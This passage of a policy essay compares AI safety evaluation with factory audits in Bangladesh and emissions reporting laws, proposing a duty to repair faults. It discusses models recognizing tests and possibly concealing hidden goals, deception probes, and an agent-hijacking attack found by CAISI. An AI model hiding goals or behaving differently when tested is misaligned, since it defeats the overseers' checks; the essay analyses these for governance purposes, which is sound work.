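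Astra's perfect score on the planted-target test is hard to interpret for this reason. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the scenario was probably easy to recognize, and notes that in half the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. That doesn't show that Astra held back because of the grading, but outsiders can't tell whether the score reflects good judgment, tuning or recognition of the test.

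### What a clean test can't prove

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that regulators increasingly want evidence that behavioral tests cannot supply. These tests observe what a model does without looking inside it. They work well for showing that a model has an ability or for measuring bias, but they can't prove that a model has no hidden goals, because a model that conceals a goal throughout the test produces the same results as a model without one.

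Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes the test.

| Chance that a model with the goal would hide it during the test | Chance that a model that passed has the goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | About 5% |
| 10% | About 1% |

Passing a test is uninformative only if the model conceals its goal perfectly. Current models make mistakes, so a pass should be some evidence of safety. But nobody knows which row of the table applies to a real model, and as models get better at recognizing tests, they probably move toward the top row.

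The paper's legal argument is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, codes and policies and concluded that none of the main ones called for claims that outsiders could fully check. But they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, and they inferred some of the demands. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu reason that such a report means little unless the developer can rule out hidden goals. They acknowledge that regulators may deliberately be asking for a careful process instead of proof. That is reasonable, provided nobody presents compliance as evidence that the model is safe.

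### Real use, surprise tests and evidence from inside

Monitoring a model in real use is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. The Volkswagens polluted on almost every trip, so a few weeks of driving could expose them. But a model with a hidden goal might misbehave only in a rare, high-stakes situation, and the misbehavior might not be detected until the harm had begun. Outsiders would also need access to the developer's records to do this monitoring.

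Developers can avoid some of these problems by building tests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last reply from a conversation and having a new model write a replacement. Everything before that reply is genuine, and no user receives a bad answer. This is harder to do with agents, because their actions change what happens next.

Unannounced tests, like the surprise back-checks in Gujarat, would make it harder for a developer to tune a model for a test or substitute a different one. An auditor could buy ordinary access under another name and ask questions the developer has never seen. But surprise does little to stop the model from recognizing a test, because it never has advance notice of a conversation and responds to clues within it. An unannounced test therefore also has to be realistic.

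As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu prefer evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple program trained to detect a pattern in the model's internal activity. In experiments they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results are promising, but the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, and a probe may not detect a kind of deception it wasn't trained on. A 1% false positive rate would also produce 10,000 false alarms in a million honest conversations.

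Seth and Sankarapu therefore want developers to supply two more kinds of evidence. One comes from disabling parts of the model to see whether its behavior changes as predicted, and the other from comparing the model before and after safety training. They concede that internal evidence could be as unreliable as behavioral tests. If a trial of their approach failed, they would want regulators to demand narrower claims. They would also revise their view if evaluators began to routinely find hidden goals without looking inside models.

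### Proving which model took the test

An attested evaluation uses secure hardware to prove which model a tester examined. The developer loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. From the model and the testing code, the hardware computes a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters either one. After the test, it signs the fingerprint and the results with a key built into the chip. The tester can check that signature without seeing the model's weights.

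This would largely solve substitution if the developer also attested the version that customers use, so that anyone could compare the fingerprints. The fingerprint would have to cover the classifiers and standing instructions as well as the weights, or Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would appear identical. Every update would also change the fingerprint, and someone would have to decide whether a new test was needed.

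Attestation does less to prevent developers from tuning models to a test. A tester could keep its questions secret inside the sealed environment, which would stop the developer from training the next model on them. The developer could still train on similar questions of its own.

Attestation can't stop a model from detecting a test. The Volkswagens that passed in California's laboratory ran the same software when they polluted on the road, so their software fingerprints would have matched.

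The technology isn't ready for the largest models either. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that secure hardware can already run probes on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but it can't yet run their full set of internal tests on models with more than 405 billion. They hope that by 2028 a developer could give European regulators a certificate from a 72-hour sealed audit. The certificate would include probe results as well as the fingerprint, so it could offer some evidence about hidden behavior if the probes proved reliable.

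## Factory inspections in Bangladesh and the duty to repair

Even an honest, realistic test protects people only if someone repairs the faults it finds. Clothing brands faced this problem after disasters in Pakistan in 2012 and Bangladesh in 2013, at factories that auditors had visited within the previous year. After the Bangladesh disaster, about 200 brands signed a contract with trade unions that made repairs compulsory. AI developers have signed no similar contract. A recent study found public evidence of a specific fix for only one in seven of the serious faults that outside evaluators had reported.

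### Audits before the disasters

A social audit checks a factory against a code of conduct that covers matters such as wages, working hours and safety. Brands order these audits or accept a certificate based on one. Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, received a certificate under the SA8000 standard on August 20, 2012, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson, but many victims died because barred exits and windows trapped them.

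SA8000 covers health and safety, so fire was within the auditors' scope, but the way they checked was weak. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes the certificate as the result of an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documents. The certifier, RINA (2018), maintained that the factory met the standard during the audit but no longer did when it burned. A former worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. If that is true, RINA could be right that the factory met the standard during the audit, and the certificate would still be worthless. According to a statement by the German retailer KiK in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK had also sent outside auditors four times "until no fire safety findings were left".

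The main problem with the audits at Rana Plaza was their limited scope. The building, which housed several clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing 1,134 people. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had audited one floor in June 2012. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018), a German government office that hears complaints about multinational companies cleared the company of joint responsibility because the audit did not cover the building's supports. Another auditor, Bureau Veritas, had worked there for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. BTW Media cites a Canadian court record showing that Loblaw had not expressly asked for a structural assessment and that the auditors weren't structural engineers.

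An engineer examined the building the day before it fell, after cracks appeared, and warned that it was unsafe. A bank and some shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back. The warning came in time, but the managers could ignore it because nobody who received it was required to act on it.

Brands' contracts with suppliers encouraged this neglect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* explains that price, volume, delivery date and quality were enforceable under these contracts, but codes of conduct usually weren't part of them. A supplier could therefore owe its buyer money for shipping shirts a week late but might owe nothing for barring its windows.

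### How the Accord made repairs compulsory

Brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh within weeks of the collapse. Covington (2018), the unions' law firm, describes it as a legally binding agreement that covered more than 1,600 suppliers. The brands paid for it through yearly fees based on how much they bought from Bangladesh, so factories neither chose nor paid their inspectors, much like the plants in Gujarat's new system.

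The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) explains the inspection and repair procedure. Each brand had to disclose all its suppliers in the country. Engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and sent their reports to the owner, the brands that bought there and the workers' representatives. The owner and the brands then wrote a repair plan that set a deadline for fixing each fault and explained who would pay. Once the Accord's chief safety inspector approved the plan, the Accord published it online with the inspection reports.

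Engineers returned every three or four months. When a factory reported a repair, the Accord listed it as "pending verification" and marked it "corrected" only after an engineer had seen it. Workers could also file safety complaints between visits, which made it harder for a factory to be safe only on inspection days.

Structural faults took longer because the first inspection was only a one-day visual check. If a building looked weak, the owner had to hire a structural engineer to test the concrete, draw accurate plans and calculate the loads. This took about 45 days, and the Accord typically needed four to six rounds of review before it approved the results. Just over a tenth of factories had to reduce the weight in their buildings immediately, for example by moving stored goods or water tanks. Engineers judged 39 buildings to be in severe and imminent danger. They recommended evacuation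 or a halt to work, and only a unanimous panel of four engineers could overrule that recommendation.

A factory that fell too far behind first received a notice from the Accord and then a warning letter from its buyers. If it still failed to cooperate, every signatory brand had to stop buying from that supplier, including from its other factories.

Brands also had to negotiate prices, loans or other terms that made repairs affordable for suppliers. If a brand failed to do so, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award. Under an ordinary code of conduct, by contrast, a brand could demand a new fire door while negotiating prices too low for the supplier to pay for it.

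### Four years of repairs

By April 2017, first inspections had produced 88,664 faults in the published repair plans.

| Type of fault | Found at first inspection | Engineer confirmed the repair | Factory reported a repair | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 34,732 | 28,654 (83%) | 2,103 | 3,975 |
| Fire | 33,833 | 21,553 (64%) | 2,692 | 9,588 |
| Structural | 20,099 | 7,239 (36%) | 4,385 | 8,475 |
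| All | 88,664 | 57,446 (65%) | 9,180 | 22,038 |

The Accord's headline figure of 77% was an average across factories, and it counted repairs that the Accord's engineers had not yet checked. From experience, the Accord expected about 23% of those repairs, or some 2,100 of 9,180, to fail inspection because the factory had fixed the fault badly or not at all. The Accord deserves credit for publishing this estimate, since few of the sustainability reports in earlier cases would have let a reader calculate one.

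Progress was slowest on structural faults, the kind that had brought down Rana Plaza. Of the factories the Accord tracked, 1,360 were behind schedule and only 39 were on track, although a single missed deadline was enough for a factory to count as behind. On follow-up visits, inspectors also found nearly 38,000 more faults, some of them new and others missed in the hurried first inspections.

The warnings had some effect. The Accord had started its escalation procedure at 578 suppliers and withdrawn it at 192 that met their requirements, while brands had to drop 71. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reports that by late 2017, average progress on repairs had reached 80% and nearly 95% of factories had removed lockable gates. The same kind of obstruction had trapped workers in Karachi.

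### Two brands in arbitration

In 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the disputes concerned whether the brands had made their suppliers meet repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that let the suppliers afford the work. The arbitrators ruled unanimously that both complaints could proceed.

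Both cases settled before a final judgment, the first in December 2017. In January 2018, the brand in the second case agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. IndustriALL called it one of the largest payments a brand had made to remedy dangers in its supply chain. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records the end of both cases that July.

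The settlements show that the unions could make a brand pay, but no tribunal decided how much a brand owes when its supplier can't afford a repair. The $2 million came to at most about $13,000 a factory, which would do little to strengthen a weak building. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret, so customers could not tell which companies had settled.

### The company-led Alliance and the evidence on safety

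Walmart, Gap and other companies, mostly North American, formed a separate program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also sent engineers, published repair plans and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But no union signed its agreement, so unions couldn't take a member company to arbitration.

Accord factories apparently didn't make many more repairs than Alliance factories, which suggests that arbitration wasn't decisive. By late 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of required repairs, and the Accord reported about 90%. The comparison is rough because each program did its own counting and the two overlapped. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) lists 274 shared factories where the Alliance had done the first inspection and the Accord would follow up on repairs. The Alliance may also have become stricter because of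 the Accord's example. Still, there is better evidence for the features both programs had (qualified engineers, public deadlines and the threat of lost orders) than for the arbitration clause.

The strongest experimental evidence from this industry comes from the Alliance, where Laura Boudreau (2024) ran a randomized trial in 84 Bangladeshi factories. In a randomly chosen group of them, brands enforced a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Enforcement improved compliance and slightly improved physical safety, with no measurable harm to productivity, wages or employment. Better-managed factories made most of the gains. The trial tested only the enforcement of committees, so its findings may not apply to structural repairs, which cost far more than meetings.

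Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023) used national labor surveys to compare garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, and found that garment workers' conditions improved substantially. Their estimate covers everything that changed in those years, including a higher minimum wage, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the Accord. Neither study shows how many lives the repairs saved. Collapses on the scale of Rana Plaza are so rare that several years without one are little evidence that the repairs prevented one, but a confirmed fire exit is an improvement even if no fire follows.

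### Cost, sovereignty and coverage

Factory owners objected that foreign brands demanded expensive repairs while still pressing for low prices. The brands' duty to make repairs affordable was supposed to address this objection, but it didn't specify how much of the cost each brand had to cover. If an owner supplied five brands, each might say that another should pay.

Owners and some officials also argued that inspecting Bangladeshi factories was the government's job and that a contract among foreign companies and unions should not replace it. The objection had merit, although state inspectors had failed to prevent the Rana Plaza collapse. In 2018 a court case threatened to close the Accord's office. A 2019 deal with the manufacturers' association let it stay open for 281 more days, Just Style reported. The Accord then handed its program in Bangladesh to the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability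 Council, which now runs it. Manufacturers sit on the council's board with brands and unions, which made the program more local but gave factory owners some power over their own inspectors.

Coverage was limited too. The Accord and the Alliance together monitored about 1,800 direct suppliers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Rana Plaza*, but both could miss subcontractors that no signatory bought from directly. The inspections also left out some dangers. After a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017, the Accord began trialling boiler checks. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* adds that a TÜV Rheinland audit of the factory never mentioned the faults the Accord had already published.

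The brands and unions signed a broader successor, the International Accord, in 2021. It now also covers Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory burned. Lawler (2026), in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*, reported in September that it had 300 signatories, its most so far. That shows many brands accept the model, but repair figures better measure whether it works.

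### What happens to faults found in AI models

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for the AI equivalent of repair figures in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and independent evaluators had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then sorted the findings in stages:

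| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the findings as outsiders' concerns. They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

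Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

Some of the faults in the 86% may no longer be in use, because the models that had them left the market before anyone fixed them. Developers may have fixed others quietly, or announced a fix without naming the evaluator who found the fault. Security can justify some of this silence. The study would count neither kind of fix, so the true repair rate is probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The same problem arises with the climate targets that companies stopped mentioning, some of which they had met or replaced.

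The figure could also be too generous, because the study counted mitigations that companies documented, and these may not work. When engineers inspected the repairs that factories in Bangladesh had reported, nearly a quarter failed.

In September 2025, OpenAI described a clear example of a documented fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the model could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI credited CAISI and said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The case was unusually easy because the flaws were partly ordinary software bugs with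 a known kind of repair, and because OpenAI's own customers would have been the victims.

A later case was less satisfactory. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. Under the Accord's rules, the repair would have stayed "pending verification".

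### What a duty to repair would need in AI

A duty to repair could start with a public list of findings, each with a severity, a deadline and a current status. Suppose an outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets dangerous biological advice from a model. The evaluator reports it privately, and the list shows only that a severe fault exists. The developer has seven days to limit the damage and sixty to repair the fault. The evaluator then tests again, and the list shows whether the repair worked. These deadlines are illustrative, but whoever sets the real ones should do so before anyone finds a fault, or they will have to be negotiated for each finding.

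The delay in publishing details departs from the Accord, but it is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak helps people use it. Telling the public about a barred window doesn't help anyone start a fire. Software companies already handle this risk by letting researchers report flaws privately before publication. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends the same for AI, with standard flaw reports and a disclosure program at each developer. It also recommends coordinating reports of flaws that work on several companies' models, because a repair at one developer leaves the others exposed.

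Retesting needs as much attention as the original test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer document each correction and the reasons for it, and that the verifier then retest the system in the settings where people use it. The verifier would also look for "regressions", or new faults caused by the repair. Regressions are a bigger concern for a model than for a building, because training a model to refuse one dangerous request can change how it answers thousands of others. Disagreements between the developer and the verifier could go to arbitration.

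Unlike a missing fire door, some faults in AI models have no known repair. Nobody knows, for example, how to make a model resist every jailbreak. Factories with weak structures had to lighten the load while engineers worked out how to strengthen the building. A developer could similarly have to switch off a feature, restrict a model to vetted customers or withdraw it until it passes a retest. Without such interim restrictions, a developer could satisfy the duty indefinitely by saying it was working on the problem. For open-weight models, the restrictions would have to come before release, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

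A missed deadline also has to count against the party responsible for the repair, as it did against factories under the Accord. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed American framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. Under that framework, an understaffed agency would let models through by default. In a better system, the repair deadline would apply to the developer, and the model would stay restricted until someone had checked the repair.

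The hardest part of the Bangladesh Accord to copy is the brands' power over their suppliers. The brands could drop 71 suppliers because more than a thousand others made similar clothes. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and a customer that has built its products on one can't easily leave. Governments and very large customers could still write repair deadlines into their contracts, with the right to withhold payment or suspend use of an affected feature. This threat would be milder than ending all business, and so more believable. The auditors that developers are now hiring under the White House accord have no comparable power, since their reports go to a committee of the developer's own board.

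The largest developers can more easily afford repairs than factory owners could. But smaller companies that build products on someone else's model often can't repair that model themselves, so the duty to repair should fall on whoever controls the faulty part. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that each company receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the other company's trade secrets.

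Someone outside the company must also be able to enforce the duty. The unions could do so in Bangladesh because they had signed the contract, and they had a strong reason to act because their members worked in the buildings. The people a dangerous AI model might harm have no such organization, so the right to bring a case would probably have to go to a public official or to the evaluator that found the fault. If the two sides can't agree on whether a fault exists or a repair worked, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests the evaluator could publish the disagreement alongside its findings. An AI agreement should also require arbitrators to name the developer, even if they keep the technical details secret, so that customers know whose model has an unrepaired fault.

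## Mandatory emissions reporting and its repeal

The Bangladesh Accord bound only the brands that signed it, but a law can make every large company report. Britain and the United States have required companies by law to publish figures on emissions or mine safety, without requiring them to improve. In three careful studies, the companies covered by these laws then cut their emissions or injuries by roughly 8% to 13% compared with similar companies. Governments have since weakened, blocked or proposed to end several sustainability reporting rules, at the same time as California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports from AI developers.

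### How researchers isolate a law's effect

Emissions were already falling in many rich countries when these laws began, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate what the laws achieved. Researchers instead use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in two groups over the same years. Jiang and colleagues did this for companies that missed their climate targets and companies that met them. If companies covered by a law cut emissions by 12% and similar companies outside it cut theirs by 4%, the law's estimated effect is 8 percentage points.

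The design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. As with the baseline of a carbon credit, nobody can observe this directly. But researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years, and they don't earn more by finding a larger effect.

### Carbon totals in British annual reports

Since late 2013, companies incorporated in Britain and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their emissions in their annual reports. They must include direct emissions, emissions from purchased energy, and a ratio such as tons per pound of sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed in other western European countries, using data from 2009 to 2018.

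The researchers took their emissions data from the EU Emissions Trading System rather than from the annual reports. Both groups owned factories covered by this carbon market, in which outside verifiers check each site's emissions every year. The researchers added up the verified figures for each owner's sites, which gave them data collected in the same way before and after the law.

The British companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per euro of production cost fell by about 13%, so the companies had not simply produced less. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

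This effect is surprisingly large given how little new information the law revealed. Each site's emissions were already in a public EU register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies had been answering CDP's questionnaire. The law mainly put each company's total emissions in a document that investors read. Downar and colleagues call this a "pillory" effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Twenty-four companies is a small group, and the same law introduced other duties, such as reporting on human rights. Companies could also have moved production outside Europe, or closed their own boilers and bought power from someone else. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same law with different emissions data and estimated a cut of about 16%.

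### American factories that could see each other's figures

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, run by the EPA, covers most industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year. In 2010 it covered more than 6,200 sites, which produced about half the country's emissions. The sites began measuring their emissions that year, but the EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this gap to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

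He compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had reported publicly for years. After publication began, the American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are expensive to ship, so companies are unlikely to have moved production abroad instead.

Tomar argues that managers used the data to compare their sites with competitors'. Sites that were dirtier than their peers in the published figures made larger cuts afterward. The pattern disappeared when he ranked the sites by more recent figures that the EPA had not yet released, which suggests that managers were reacting to the published ones. The spread of emissions within industries also shrank by 20% to 31%.

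He found no significant cut when sites first had to measure their emissions and report them privately to the EPA. This evidence is weaker because he had to estimate emissions for the years before the program. The effect of publication was larger in states whose senators favored climate action, which suggests that companies were also worried about future laws. He found no strong sign of pressure from customers, investors or the public.

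Other researchers are less positive about the program. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies under it reduced their emissions relative to their size but not their total emissions. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarizes a study by Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang, which found that power plants above the reporting threshold lowered their emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned small, exempt plants appear to have shifted production to them, and emission rates at those plants rose by 25% to 56%. Measuring only the covered plants would have overstated the benefit.

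The program's figures are also less reliable than Europe's because companies certify their own reports. EPA software checks the reports for errors, and the agency could fine a company up to $37,500 a day for a false report, but it had taken no enforcement action by the time of Tomar's study. Some of the measured cut could therefore reflect misreporting rather than lower emissions.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

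American mining companies already reported injuries to a federal safety agency, which put the records on its website. A 2010 law required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to repeat this information in their financial reports and to file a notice whenever an inspector found an imminent danger. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared registered companies' mines with mines whose owners weren't registered.

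Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Government inspectors issue the citations, so the drop in citations doesn't depend on companies' own reports. Productivity also fell by 0.9%, so improving safety may involve a tradeoff.

When an imminent-danger order appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the safety agency's website, the company's share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when the order appeared only on the website. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' required safety disclosures. Mines may have become safer for a reason other than investors' reactions, such as managers not wanting to sign a bad record.

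| Law | Covered group | Comparison group | Estimated effect | What became easier to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British carbon reporting | 24 listed companies | 104 listed companies elsewhere in Europe | 8% lower emissions | Company totals, in annual reports |
| US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | American industrial sites | Canadian sites | 7.9% lower emissions | Each site's emissions, mostly published for the first time |
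| US mine-safety filings | Mines of SEC-registered owners | Other mines | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Records already on a government website |

### What the three laws have in common

All three laws produced numbers in standard units, such as tons of carbon dioxide or injuries, about a named company or site. Readers could compare each number with the previous year's and with a competitor's. A manager who learns that a rival makes cement with a fifth less fuel knows that improvement is possible and roughly how much, which the manager could not learn from a paragraph about the rival's commitment to efficiency.

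None of the studies directly compared numerical reports with narrative ones, so they can't prove that the numbers caused the improvement. They also can't show how much total emissions fell, because production may have moved to exempt sites or other countries. The American program's effect seems to have depended partly on fear of regulation, so the same law might achieve less when companies don't expect to be regulated.

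### Checking figures that are worth money

Underreporting emissions in an annual report may protect a company's image, and in a carbon market it also saves money. Each company in the EU system needs one allowance for every ton it emits. The European Commission (2025) gives an average forward price of €83.59 for 2022. At that price, a factory that hid 10,000 tons would have saved about €836,000.

The EU divides the checking among several bodies. A government authority must approve a factory's plan for monitoring its emissions before the year begins. The factory follows the plan, writes a yearly report, and has an accredited verifier check it. It must submit the verified report by March 31 and surrender its allowances by September 30, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. A national accreditation body oversees the verifiers. The authority also carries out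 spot checks as part of the yearly cycle (European Commission, 2022).

A company that hands over too few allowances pays €100 for each missing ton, an amount that rises with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. The company must still obtain the missing allowances, so paying the fine is never cheaper than complying. But this fine applies to companies whose reports reveal a shortfall. The authority can punish a company for hiding emissions only if it or the verifier discovers them.

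EU law doesn't require the authorities to inspect sites, although the European Commission recommends it and the EU's auditors have asked for more inspections. The Commission credits self-monitoring and outside verification with a high level of compliance, but a compliance rate mostly shows that companies filed verified reports and surrendered enough allowances. To learn how many of the reports were accurate, someone would have to repeat a sample of the measurements, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

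### Forged coal tests in China

China's government did make such a check. Its national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power companies, which calculated their emissions from how much coal they burned and the coal's carbon content. A plant that had not tested its coal had to use a high default value for carbon content, 0.03356 tons of carbon per gigajoule of heat.

The default gave plants a strong reason to forge tests. Each ton of carbon becomes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide when it burns, so a plant that used the default and burned enough coal to release 10 million gigajoules of heat would report about 1.23 million tons of carbon dioxide. A forged test result of 0.027 tons of carbon per gigajoule would lower that to 0.99 million, and the plant would need about 240,000 fewer allowances.

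From October to December 2021, the environment ministry sent 31 teams around the country to sample coal and check companies' records, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*. In March 2022 it named four firms that had advised power companies, tested their coal or verified their reports. The charges differed from firm to firm, according to a correction to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data*.

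S&P Global (2022) describes the ministry's findings. Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, told plants that had not kept their old coal samples to prepare fake ones. It promised clients in its contract that it would turn losses on allowances into profits. The Liaoning Dongmei laboratory changed the dates on coal tests. Staff of Qingdao Xinuo, a verifier, mainly walked around the sites and took pictures. At SinoCarbon, another verifier, the people who signed the reports had not done the checking. SinoCarbon admitted errors, but blamed quarantine rules and said that companies had deceived it with false documents.

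Under China's rules, provincial governments could hire and pay the verifiers, so plants did not necessarily choose who checked them. Removing that conflict of interest is apparently not enough if nobody repeats the verifiers' work. Even an honest verifier who only reads documents will accept a well-forged coal test.

The government responded by changing the incentives as well as the penalties. SinoCarbon itself blamed the high default value for the fraud (S&P Global, 2022), and in June 2022 the ministry lowered it by about 8%, which made forgery less profitable. That November, as more plants used proper carbon accounting, it proposed stricter emissions benchmarks for coal plants (S&P Global, *China tightens emissions benchmarks for coal plants in national carbon market*, 2022). National regulations that took effect in May 2024 increased the fines for false data and barred firms from both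 preparing and verifying emissions reports in the same province.

### Governments retreat

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, was the most ambitious reporting law. It would eventually have required about 50,000 companies to report on topics ranging from emissions to working conditions. The largest companies published their first reports in 2025, but that year the EU postponed the requirement for most of the others. An amendment that became law in early 2026 limits the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly revenue, which excludes the great majority of the original 50,000.

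The EU also dropped its planned move to reasonable assurance, so the companies still covered need only limited assurance. The EU's advisers on reporting standards proposed cutting mandatory data points by about 60%.

In September 2025, the US EPA proposed ending the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which Tomar studied, for nearly every kind of site. The proposal would suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034, when a delayed federal charge on methane emissions is due to begin.

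The SEC's climate rule has never taken effect. The agency adopted it in March 2024, paused it a month later after opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. That September, the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defense. The rule would have required large listed companies to disclose climate risks and, if the figures mattered to investors, their emissions. Tomar (2023) expected the rule to work differently from the EPA program, possibly by increasing investor scrutiny.

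In California, by contrast, SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their emissions every year. The state's air regulator set August 10, 2026, as the first deadline for reporting direct emissions and those from purchased energy. Reporting of emissions from suppliers and customers starts in 2027. The law raises the required assurance from limited to reasonable in 2030, a step the EU has now abandoned. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, and the regulator promised not to punish companies for incomplete first reports if they had made a good-faith effort.

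SB 261, a companion law, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to describe how climate change might damage their business. In November 2025, a federal appeals court blocked it while considering a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, who argue that both laws force companies to speak on a contested subject. The court refused to block SB 253. Its order gave no reasons, so it doesn't establish that requirements to report numbers are more likely to survive a legal challenge than requirements to describe risks in prose.

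### The case for asking for less

Supporters of the cutbacks have a reasonable argument about cost. The EU's original standards contained more than a thousand data points, and a company had to collect many of them whether or not anyone would use them. Large companies also passed the work on to small suppliers by sending them questionnaires. The EPA estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to $2.4 billion.

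Some critics object to any use of securities law for social purposes. Burton (2016), in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, made that case against several disclosure rules, including the mine-safety rule. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, adds that this rule stretches the legal idea of what matters to investors, yet doesn't cover mines whose owners aren't registered with the SEC.

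The research partly supports this case. It shows benefits from a few numbers that readers could compare, but gives no reason to think that adding hundreds more helps. A law that kept emissions figures and dropped most of the narrative might lose little. One could defend the EU's cut in data points on these grounds, provided the emissions figures remain.

That defense doesn't work for the EPA's proposal, which would end the kind of rule best supported by evidence. Many companies have already paid for their measuring systems, so ending the program would save less than never having started it. It would also interrupt an emissions record that began in 2010, and a later government could not go back and measure the missing years. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground also have a reason to object, because they use the program to document their claims for a federal tax credit.

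Raising a size threshold also has a drawback, since the study of power plants suggests that companies will shift activity to whatever a law exempts. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for mandatory ones because companies can stop mentioning an embarrassing figure, as many did with their 2020 climate targets.

### What AI developers must now publish

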